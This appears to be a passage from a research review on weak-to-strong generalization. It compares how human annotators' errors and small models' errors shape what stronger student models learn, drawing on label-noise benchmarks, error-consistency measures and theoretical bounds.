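The pattern also holds for models released up to April 2026. Nakamura and colleagues held out one of their three coders at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed. On the seven tasks where the coders were more consistent, the 13 models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of the rest. There were only two possible labels, so when the other two coders disagreed, the held-out coder was always in the majority, and the 66% is how often models matched the majority label when the coders split two to one. The models also disagreed with each other much more on these texts.

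*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbot replies rated by five people. A language model judge chose the raters' most common rating more often when more of them agreed. When all five agreed, the judge matched them 93% of the time on a two-option version of the rating but 63% of the time on the full scale.

### Measuring how many errors two labellers share

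Suppose two labellers are each 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items. If both are instead wrong on 12% of items, then each labeller shares 60% of its errors with the other (12 of 20 percentage points).

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, adjusts for accuracy. It looks at how often two labellers are both right or both wrong:

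κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the example, both are right on 72% of items and both are wrong on 12%, so the observed overlap is 84%. Each is right on 80% of items, so independent errors would give an overlap of 64% + 4% = 68%. The overlap corrected for chance is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items.

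A high value can occur without any shared misconception, because some items are harder than others. If all the errors fall on the hardest third of the items, and each labeller independently gets 60% of those wrong, both will be wrong on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of that third, which is 12% of the whole dataset, the same as before.

It therefore also matters whether the labellers give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models' answers match on questions that both get wrong. Across 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger set, mostly with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike* uses a related measure that also accounts for the probability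 each model gives to every option.

When a wrong option is tempting, the overlap can be much higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer out of nine.

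These figures compare models with other models. Using the measure to compare people with a small model on NLI would require gold labels that don't come from the crowd. It would also require a different baseline, because each example has only two wrong labels, so errors chosen at random would match half the time. The measure is useless for yes-or-no labels because each question has only one wrong answer.

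### Experts, crowds and models on the same items

Several studies compare the quality of human and model labels, but most of the models are far bigger than a typical weak supervisor. Even a model with 7 billion parameters is 14 times the size of the Qwen model that EleutherAI used.

Nahum and colleagues looked at four datasets in which people had judged whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Their four models, combined, disagreed with the original label on 17.5% to 39.4% of items, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then relabelled the disputed items without seeing either label. They concluded that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. In one case, annotators had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016. When the models were more than 95% confident that a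 label was wrong, the researchers agreed with them over two-thirds of the time.

The same study paid Mechanical Turk workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07. The experts' kappa was 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards, but it was measured only on disputed items, where the crowd's kappa was about zero. The workers were lightly screened, and Nahum and colleagues say they deliberately studied the low end of the market. The study's gold labels also favour the models somewhat, because the experts never checked items on which the models agreed with the original label. Even so, Llama 3 8B got only 55% of the yes-or-no answers right, against 83% for GPT-4, so a model of this size can label as poorly as a careless crowd.

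Nakamura and colleagues also found crowdworkers less reliable than large models. They recruited 165 crowdworkers and gave each one 20 texts from a single task. The crowdworkers agreed with the three PhD students much less than the recent models did. Like the models, they were more divided on the texts that divided the students. The comparison slightly favors the models, because half of the 20 texts were the ones on which the models agreed most, and GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped draft the instructions. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how research papers describe their annotators, people extracting this information agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, and the best model agreed with them 79.9% of the time.

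A confusion matrix shows which labels get mixed up, which agreement scores don't, by recording how often items with each true label are given each possible label. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew up such matrices for SemEval, a dataset about how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. One set of labels came from Llama 3 70B, another from randomly flipping labels, and a third from 164 labelling rules written by experts.

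Random flipping gave every class a similar error rate and spread the errors evenly. Llama's errors were concentrated in certain classes, which it tended to confuse with related ones, and two other language models showed similar patterns. The rules' errors resembled Llama's more than the random ones, though the rules were wrong only 16% of the time and Llama about half the time. The study supports the earlier warning against creating a weak supervisor by flipping labels at random. It is less informative about people because it includes no human annotators. Llama 3 70B also isn't a small model.

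### Crowd labels that come from a machine

Another problem with comparisons to recent crowds is that some workers may be asking a language model for the answer. Nahum and colleagues cite work by Veselovsky and colleagues on this but give no rate themselves. The best-known estimate, from Veselovsky and colleagues' 2023 study, is that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. The sample was small, and people have more reason to use a chatbot to write a summary than to choose between three labels. Models have also become better and easier to use since then, so the rate in current labelling work could be higher or lower.

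Crowd workers could not have used ChatGPT to label SNLI, MultiNLI or ChaosNLI, because these datasets predate it. For newer data, researchers can make copying harder, as Nakamura and colleagues did by disabling copy and paste and screening for bots, but a worker can still retype a short text or photograph the screen. Labels obtained this way would contain a large model's mistakes, so an experiment meant to compare human supervisors with small models could end up comparing large models with small ones.

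## Do differently structured errors teach a strong model different things?

People's errors and a small model's errors differ in several ways, but these differences matter for weak-to-strong experiments only if they change what the student learns. The simplest check is to keep the number of wrong labels fixed and change which items are mislabeled. Burns and colleagues did this with artificial errors in an appendix to their 2023 paper. Other researchers have compared artificial errors with errors people made.

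### Equally accurate labels with different errors

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues ran the science questions in SciQ through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the model's internal state for each question as a long list of numbers, called features. The supervisors and students were linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from these features while the model itself stays fixed. A supervisor could use only the first *k* features, but the student could use all of them, so it could copy any supervisor exactly by ignoring the features that the supervisor lacked.

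The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions and had them label another 13,000. Students trained on these labels barely improved on their supervisors. On a two-answer task, a student that is always right agrees with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. These students agreed far more often, which means they had learned their supervisors' mistakes.

Next, the researchers took gold labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. None of the features predicts which labels were flipped, so the errors average out, as they do when a student learns from single human votes.

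The case that mixes random and systematic errors is the most relevant to human annotators. A supervisor with 300 features produced the labels, and some of them were then flipped at random. A student with all the features recovered roughly the accuracy of the original supervisor, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

If students always behaved like this, PGR would depend on the mix of errors. Suppose labels are 80% accurate and the ceiling is 100%. If 15 of the 20 points of error are random and 5 are systematic, the student scores 95% and PGR is 0.75. If the split is reversed, the student scores 85% and PGR is 0.25. In practice, random errors do some harm when training data is limited, and a student may correct some systematic errors with knowledge from pretraining.

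In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on six sets of labels for each dataset. One set came from a small model as usual. For the other five they flipped gold labels until the accuracy matched the small model's, choosing the items in different ways:

- at random
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the items on which the ceiling model was most confidently right

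PGR varied widely between the six sets, and so did the course of training. With a small model's errors, students often generalised well at first and later began to fit the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students fitted them much sooner, presumably because "give the opposite answer if the prompt is long" is an easy rule to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

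Burns and colleagues don't consider random errors a good model of human supervision. Errors on the items that are hardest for the ceiling model may be closer to human errors, since the same items tend to be hard for both people and models.

An extreme test made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak label as somebody's opinion and asked what the model thought. The student could then fit its training labels perfectly by repeating the opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra confidence loss. This is a worst case, because no human dataset prints the annotator's answer in the question, but it shows that a strong model's knowledge of the task does not stop it from copying weak labels when copying is easier.

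People also tend to be right on easy items and wrong on hard ones, so their correct labels may not cover the cases that matter most. Burns and colleagues tested this separately by training models only on easy items with gold labels. In chess, models trained on puzzles with low difficulty ratings did about as well on the hardest puzzles as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. On the language datasets, large models trained on easy items often did well overall. However, the researchers had to define "easy" mostly by which models got an item right or by asking GPT-4 to compare items, and GPT-4's ratings matched other measures of difficulty better in mathematics than in some language tasks. It is therefore still unclear how far correct human labels on easy items carry over to hard ones.

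### Errors that people really made

Burns and colleagues' artificial errors show that the structure of errors matters, but they don't show how human errors are structured. Research on label noise, meaning wrong labels in training data, is more helpful here. Most of it was not designed to test weak-to-strong learning, but it uses a similar set-up, in which a pretrained model learns from imperfect labels and researchers score it against better ones.

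Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, made realistic errors out of disagreements between annotators. They had three ways to do it:

1. **Dissenting label.** Replace randomly chosen final labels with labels from annotators who disagreed with them.
2. **Dissenting worker.** Pick one annotator and use all of that person's labels that differ from the final ones, then add more annotators until the error rate is high enough. This keeps each person's habits intact.
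3. **Crowd majority.** Where experts and the crowd's majority disagree, use the crowd's label.

They applied these to 1,827 tweets in which 17 experts had marked each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and crowdworkers had later labelled the same words. Chong and colleagues produced versions with error rates from 0 to 20% and trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model from 2021, on each. For comparison, they made two kinds of synthetic error. Uniform noise picks words at random and replaces their labels with random others. Class-dependent noise also picks words at random, but is more likely to swap labels that are often confused.

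With both kinds of synthetic error, accuracy on clean test labels stayed high even at high error rates. With the more challenging human errors, it fell steadily as the error rate rose, while the score on test labels with the same kind of errors appeared to go up. Anyone who used the crowd's labels as gold labels would have thought the student was improving when it was getting worse.

Human errors depend on the text, so a model can learn them. An unusual use of a word, for example, misleads many annotators in the same way. Chong and colleagues also found that human errors were harder to spot than random ones. A trained model usually gives a random wrong label a very low probability, but the model in their study gave many human errors probabilities as high as those it gave correct labels. The researchers saw the same with wrong labels already present in a set of film reviews, which crowdworkers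 had confirmed were wrong.

Their method probably overstates how systematic the errors in ordinary human labels are, though, because it uses the errors that remain after a majority vote. Individual votes would also contain careless mistakes. Some of the dissenting labels may also be defensible.

### One dataset with six kinds of error

*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compares several sources of labelling error on the same text. The task is named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a sentence and marking each as a person, place, organisation or other name. The 5,885 training sentences from news articles come with one carefully corrected set of labels and six imperfect sets.

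Two of these label sets came from 47 crowdworkers. "Crowd" is their majority vote. "Best-case crowd" uses the correct label if any annotator gave it and the majority label otherwise, which is what a perfect method of combining their votes would produce. The "expert" labels are the dataset's original ones. The others came from matching words against lists of known names, a vote among 16 automatic labellers such as rules and older models, and GPT-3.5.

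The researchers also made a simulated version of each set by measuring how often each label was mistaken for each other label, then introducing errors at those rates in random places. They trained XLM-RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, on every version and tested it on corrected labels. Scores are F1, which combines the share of real names the model found with the share of its answers that were right. The model scored 94.0 when trained on clean labels.

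We can estimate PGR for each set from the labels' own F1 and the clean-label score. The estimate is rough because the labels' F1 is measured on the training sentences and the student's on the test sentences.

| Source of labels | Error rate | Student's F1, real errors | Student's F1, simulated errors | Rough PGR, real | Rough PGR, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | – | – |
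| Best-case crowd | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Crowd majority | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Lists of names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 16 automatic labellers | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Students trained on either set of crowd labels beat the labels, but they recovered less of the gap than students trained on simulated errors. The F1 difference between real and simulated errors was 2.5 points on average and 1.8 points for the crowd majority. The crowd majority result is not strong evidence on its own, because there were three training runs each and scores on the simulated labels varied by about a point between runs. However, the simulated crowd labels contained more errors than the real ones (41.3% against 36.6%), so the raw scores understate the difference. For the 16 automatic labellers, real errors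 did less harm than simulated ones.

The expert labels have no PGR because they were slightly more accurate than the ceiling model. Even so, their 5.5% error rate lowered the student's F1 by more than four points, while a similar rate of simulated errors lowered it by almost nothing. About three-quarters of the experts' errors were the right name marked as the wrong type. Some of these may reflect a different convention from the one in the corrected labels, and a student could learn that convention as easily as a mistake.

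Crowd annotators marked "Swiss" as a place and took "Sunday" for a name, whereas the simulation marked "Grand Prix" as a place and "cycling" as a name. A reader could make the crowd's mistakes again in the next article. Students trained on the crowd's labels did repeat them, scoring poorly on names that were mislabelled in training. At the lower error rates, students trained on simulated errors got mislabelled names right almost as often as correctly labelled ones.

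Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained models for 100 passes through the data to see when they began to fit the wrong labels. With simulated errors, the models at first matched the correct labels better than the noisy ones they were training on, and only later memorised the errors. With real errors, this early phase was missing. Students in the OpenAI experiments often had such a phase when they learned from a small model. This contrast could reflect a real difference between human and small-model errors, or just the different tasks and much larger students.

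The structure of the errors affects which remedies can work. If students learn the task first and the errors later, stopping early helps. For the crowd majority labels, stopping at the ideal moment raised F1 only from 70.5 to 71.0. Training only on sentences whose labels had no errors raised it to 86.0, but finding those sentences required the correct labels. Of the six practical methods tested, the best for these labels reached 74.1.

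### A larger test with sellers' mistakes

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) reports a much wider gap between real and synthetic errors. Its dataset has 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, in 5,692 categories. Of these products, 15% originally appeared in the wrong category, and staff later identified the right one, sometimes after a customer complained. The weak supervisors here are therefore marketplace users, not paid annotators.

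The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa on these labels and on synthetic versions with the same error rate. One synthetic version swapped categories at random, and a harder one swapped categories that a trained model tends to confuse. They also tried nine methods for handling wrong labels. The table gives accuracy on correct labels for standard training and three of these methods.

| Training method | Clean labels | Random swaps | Confusable swaps | Real errors |
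|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 72.0% | 70.8% | 63.7% |
| Early-learning regularization | 74.8% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 63.7% |
| Generalized Jensen–Shannon loss | 74.6% | 73.3% | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| Self-paced learning | 74.9% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 59.1% |

With standard training, synthetic errors lowered the score by three or four points, and real ones lowered it by 11. Early-learning regularization, which discourages a model from abandoning its early predictions, helped with the confusable swaps but not with the real errors. The Jensen–Shannon loss, a replacement for cross-entropy, helped only with random swaps. Self-paced learning drops the training items that the model fits worst, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. It made results worse on the real errors, and Rączkowska and colleagues suspect this was because it dropped useful examples from rare categories. Part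 of the reason may also be that human errors don't stand out, as Chong and colleagues found.

The researchers also measured how often the model predicted the same wrong category as the seller on mislabelled products it had not trained on. The rate was close to zero for random swaps and 2–8% for confusable swaps and a similar type of error, but it rose to as much as 70% during training for real errors. At 70%, the model would repeat the seller's mistake on about 10.5% of all products (70% of 15%). That is close to the 11 points of lost accuracy, though the model would have got some of those products wrong anyway.

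The errors were concentrated in certain categories. Sellers often listed safety shoes under ankle boots or derby shoes, and all-season tyres under summer tyres. In some categories, most products were misplaced, so the model saw more wrong examples than right ones.

The way the dataset was collected may exaggerate the effect. The correctly labelled products are bestsellers, while the mislabelled ones came from complaints and clean-ups, so the two groups may differ in ways that help a model tell them apart. Sellers might also choose a wrong category because it gets more views, which isn't an error of judgement. And 85% of the labels were right, while the model scored only 74.9% with clean training data, so the supervisor was better than the ceiling and PGR would be meaningless. The study gives good evidence that a model can learn people's mistakes and apply them to new items, but weaker evidence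 about how much a typical crowd's labels would limit a strong student.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Chong et al., Merdjanovska et al. and Rączkowska et al. all used models from 2019 to 2021, which are far smaller than current ones and much less capable without task-specific training. A stronger student's prior knowledge may keep it from learning some of the errors these models learned.

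*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used somewhat newer models, but only with random errors. In one task, three models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from data with some of the labels flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, all three scored about 91%, well above the labels' 80% accuracy. With 40% flipped, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) scored 85.1%, GPT-2 (124 million) scored 75.5%, and Qwen2 (0.5 billion) scored 57.7%, slightly below the labels' 60%. Random errors average out in theory, but they may not for a particular model and training recipe.

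The largest model coped best, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Chance also seems to affect the scores, since Llama 2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped (95.1%) than with none (94.1%). The paper also cites Zhu and colleagues, who found in 2022 that BERT coped well with synthetic errors but much less well with realistic ones that depend on the item. Testing human errors on much stronger students would give better evidence about weak-to-strong generalization than any of these results.

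### Why a student corrects some mistakes and copies others

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain mathematically when a student will correct its supervisor. Their central idea is that the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes when it can't fit them without making additional errors.

Suppose a labeller marks one very positive film review as negative but labels dozens of similar reviews correctly. A student model that treats similar reviews alike can match the wrong label only by also getting the similar ones wrong, so its training loss is lower if it predicts that they are all positive. If the labeller marks all the similar reviews as negative too, the student can copy the mistake without increasing its training loss.

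To make this precise, Lang and colleagues define each item's neighbours, for example its paraphrases. They take all items with the same true label and let α be the share that the supervisor gets wrong. A number *c* describes how well the mislabelled items are mixed in with the correctly labelled ones. Take any large enough group of correctly labelled items, and call its share of all the correctly labelled items *u*. At least a share *c* × *u* of the mislabelled items must then be neighbours of something in the group. If the student gives every item the same answer as its neighbours, and fits the weak labels reasonably well, then

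student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3*c*/2)

The full theorem adds a penalty for items where the student's answer changes between neighbours. Without an assumption about neighbours, the bound would be the disagreement plus α, which is never lower than the supervisor's error rate.

For example, suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of items and the student disagrees with its labels on 15%. If *c* is 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.11, so the student must have corrected many of the supervisor's mistakes. If *c* is 0.2, the bound is 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.29, which is above the supervisor's own error rate and so doesn't guarantee any improvement.

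Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews, using a crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of text representations from a pretrained model. On negative reviews, where *c* was estimated at 0.85, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive reviews, *c* was about 0.50, so the theory did not guarantee any improvement. The rule was wrong on 33% of these reviews, and the student's worst run on 35%. These results fit the theory, but they come from one dataset with an artificial supervisor.

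The same example shows that whether an error is learnable depends on the student. A classifier whose only input is which words a review contains could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule perfectly, including its mistakes. The rule is harder to reproduce for a student with a richer representation, in which reviews with similar meanings are close together.

Applied to human annotators, the theory would predict that student models correct slips, because the annotator or a colleague will usually label similar items correctly. It would also predict that they are less likely to correct shared misconceptions. If most annotators believe a medical myth, they will mislabel every paraphrase of it, so most of the items similar to a mislabelled one will be mislabelled too. But the theory assumes that a label depends only on the item, which is true of a small classifier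 but not of a group of annotators who take turns.

Li and Cai reach a related conclusion about choosing between supervisors. They study students that are linear, like the probes in the SciQ experiment, and measure squared error instead of accuracy. In the simplest case, a supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

supervisor's error = learnable part + unlearnable part

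student's error = learnable part + the error it would make with gold labels

The student filters out the unlearnable part of its supervisor's error and inherits the rest in full. It beats its supervisor only if the unlearnable part is larger than the error the student would make anyway. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' squared error averages 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also simulated a set of supervisors and compared how accurate each was with how useful it was to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors differ this much.

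### How to tell which kind of error dominates

Human labels contain both kinds of error, in proportions that vary by task. So even if a crowd and a small model are equally accurate, the crowd could be the better supervisor on one task and the worse one on another.

If researchers collect several votes per item and the majority vote is much more accurate than a single vote, much of the error was random. A student is likely to learn the errors that remain after the vote, and Rączkowska and colleagues' measure can show whether it learned them. Researchers can count how often the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on items outside the training set. A student trained on gold labels provides a baseline, since models tend to give some wrong answers whatever labels they are trained on.

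Both checks need gold labels. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't replace them. They construct two cases in which the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the true answers differ. The student does better than a given supervisor in one case and worse in the other. So comparing the predictions of the crowd, the small model and their students won't show which supervisor to use.

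Weighting the supervisors well may not take many gold labels. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the expected loss from weighting them badly is at most proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*, where *m* is the number of supervisors and *n* the number of gold labels. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the student. With only a crowd and a small model as supervisors, *m* − 1 is 1, so a modest set of expert labels could be enough if the result carries over from linear students to fine-tuned language models.

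## Are human errors easier for a strong model to imitate?

In Lang and colleagues' theory, a student can copy a mistake that recurs on similar items. The concern about imitation saliency is that the student may also have learned the mistake before the experiment began, because language models learn to predict text written by people, including wrong homework answers and forum posts that repeat a myth. In theoretical work from 2022, Christiano and colleagues called a model a "human simulator" if it predicts what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer.

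Suppose 80% of a crowd's labels are right, and half of the wrong ones are mistakes that most people make. A student that gives the true answer matches 80% of its training labels, while one that predicts the typical person's answer matches 90%. If both strategies are equally easy to learn, training favours imitating the typical person. A small model's labels could contain just as many predictable mistakes, but the student would have to learn them from the fine-tuning data alone.

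A theoretical result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) suggests why ease of fitting matters. In regression, where the labels are numbers, the student's true error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the student's remaining error on the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. A student that fits every label perfectly has a misfit of zero, so the result guarantees it no gain.

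### Larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test items. With ordinary fine-tuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student was copying some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of two-option items, and the student gives the same answer on 95% of those. If the student repeats half of the supervisor's mistakes, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%. If it repeats 70% of them, its accuracy is 75.5%.

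Larger students repeated a smaller share of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students. This is surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels, and the training rewarded them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In a few settings, students trained with it matched the gold labels more often than the weak labels.

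Large students still learned some of the errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. The decline in copying may also depend on the set-up. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), overall agreement with the supervisor under ordinary training fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 as students got larger, though this figure includes items the supervisor got right.

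The trend could reverse with human labels. A larger model is usually better at predicting the right answer, which helps it avoid imitating wrong labels from any source. But it is also better at predicting human text, which could make human mistakes easier for it to imitate. Only the first effect clearly applies when the supervisor is a small model.

### How well do models predict annotators' votes?

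The imitation argument assumes that models can predict human answers accurately. Studies of ChaosNLI test this by comparing a model's probabilities with the label distribution, usually with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions *p* and *q* with average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2,

JSD = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes that JSD is the same in both directions and runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. The ChaosNLI studies report its square root, which, with natural logarithms, is about 0.25 if people split 60/40 and the model predicts 90/10.

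Zhang and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 500 of the MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT on all 1,599. The human figure comes from a second group of annotators who labelled 200 items.

| Predictor of the label distribution | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Second group of 100 annotators | 0.069 |
| RoBERTa, single labels | 0.308 |
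| RoBERTa, single labels, confidence reduced afterwards | 0.233 |
| RoBERTa, plus 1,000 items with ten votes each | 0.190 |
| BERT, single labels | 0.335 |
| BERT, plus about 36,000 items with majority labels | 0.302 |
| BERT, plus the same items with five-vote distributions | 0.262 |

Training on several people's votes helped, but both models remained far from the human figure. Zhou and colleagues also found a large gap after trying four ways of improving the predictions.

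Some of the improvement is weak evidence that a model can predict people, because reducing RoBERTa's confidence on every item lowered the divergence without changing any of its top answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this smoothing can also produce implausible distributions. Annotators often hesitate between "neutral" and one of the other labels but rarely split between "entailment" and "contradiction", whereas smoothing adds probability to both of those labels.

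Newer models' answers are only a moderately good substitute for a crowd's. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected one label per item from each of 32 models and compared the spread of labels with that of the human labels in ChaosNLI. They converted the squared error into an equivalent number of human votes. One random vote has an expected squared error of 1 − Σ*h*ⱼ², where *h*ⱼ is the share of annotators who chose label *j*, and averaging *k* votes divides this by *k*. On the MultiNLI items, one vote's expected error is about 0.454 and the panel's error was 0.197, so the 32 models together were as accurate as 0.454/0.197 ≈ 2.3 human votes. On the SNLI items, they were as accurate as about 3.8 votes. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because their errors overlap.

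*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that such a panel matched people less closely on items where people disagreed more. To match the human distribution, about 19% of the panel's votes would have had to change on the third of items with the least human disagreement, and about 35% on the third with the most. Models tended to converge on one answer where people were divided. But neither study asked the models to predict people's answers, so a model might have answered differently if that had been its task.

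In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models with 8 to 671 billion parameters the original annotation guidelines for hate speech, emotion and chatbot preference datasets, and asked what share of annotators would choose a label. One test used only items on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority. Always guessing 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points on these items. Ordinary chat models that answered directly were off by 22 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset. The comparison is unfair to the models because the constant guess assumes that every item is contested, but it shows that they often failed to detect the disagreement.

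Model size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting how annotators split on these divided items. Larger models tended to do better at the first task in 26 of 30 settings, but at the second in only 17. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models in most comparisons on the divided items. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the responses and found that those from the reasoning models were usually based on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way.

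These results may understate the risk of imitation, because students in weak-to-strong experiments are fine-tuned, not just prompted. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model, on thousands of items with several human labels each, and it beat the best prompted model on the items that divided annotators in four of the five datasets. A model can evidently learn to predict annotators from human labels even when prompting doesn't work.

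Weak labels can also teach the student to predict how one particular person would label. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), models learned to predict individual annotators' ratings of texts. Including an identifier for each annotator brought the predictions closer to the real ratings on texts that annotators disagreed about. A student trained on weak labels from only one annotator wouldn't need the identifier to learn that person's habits.

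### Do models fall for the same wrong answers?

Exam questions with one right answer give a cleaner test than disagreement does, because disagreement isn't the same as error. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 four-option questions that students had answered, and correlated the probability a model gave to each wrong option with the share of students who picked it. For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options.

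This supports the idea that models absorb human misconceptions, but it weakens the contrast with small models. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the size EleutherAI used as a supervisor, chose the wrong answer that students chose most often 51.6% of the time. Small language models also learn from human text, so some of their weak labels will contain the same mistakes people make. A strong student model may already have learned to predict these mistakes too.

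Asking models to simulate students doesn't seem to work much better. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models played students of different ability levels in mathematics. They predicted which questions students would find hard, but their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31–47% of items, modestly above chance. Models that were weaker at mathematics mostly simulated students better. If that holds more widely, stronger models won't automatically be better at reproducing weak labellers' mistakes.

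Other work finds that models' errors partly resemble people's. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could make people and models fail on the same version. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that people and models made similar kinds of mistakes, but that task order affected models less strongly and less consistently than people.

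### Why imitation may be harder than it sounds

Pretraining data also contains corrections. A web page about the belief that people use only 10% of their brains will often explain that the belief is false. A model trained on such pages can predict both the popular answer and the right one. Whether it gives the popular answer after fine-tuning depends on how much fine-tuning on the weak labels rewards that answer, which tests of prediction alone can't measure.

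Much of the variation between annotators is also impossible to predict from the item. On the MultiNLI items that Li and colleagues sampled, two random annotators would disagree about 45% of the time. Even someone who knew each item's exact label distribution, but not who cast each vote, could correctly guess at most √(1 − 0.454), or about 74%, of single votes. The limit would be higher on an ordinary dataset because these items are unusually contested, but no student can predict slips or which of several readings an unknown person will choose.

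A student trained on single human votes may therefore repeat few of its supervisors' mistakes without being any better at resisting their shared misconceptions.

### Benchmarks the student may have seen before

A strong model may also give the right answer because it saw the gold labels during pretraining. SNLI, MultiNLI and ChaosNLI have been available online with their labels for years. If a student's pretraining text included this data, the weak labels might only prompt it to recall the gold ones, and the high PGR would look like generalisation.

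The pretraining leakage that Burns and colleagues describe is a milder form of this problem. They suspect it helps prompting more than fine-tuning, but left this for future work. Memorised labels are hard to rule out on a popular dataset, so the safest test uses newly written items whose labels have never been published.

ChaosNLI allows a rough check for memorization, because its new majority label differs from the old gold label on many items. If a student trained on the new votes still gives the old labels, it may have memorized them. But the old labels were often defensible, so the student could have reached them without memorization.

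Both students were trained on the same text, so exposure affects a comparison between human and small-model supervisors less than it affects the PGR of either. But if both students have memorized most of the answers, both will score close to the ceiling, and any difference between the supervisors will be hard to see.

### A direct test of imitation

Researchers could settle the question by counting how often students repeat the mistakes of their human or small-model supervisors on new items, again with a student trained on gold labels as the baseline. The human and small-model labels would need to be equally accurate on the same items.

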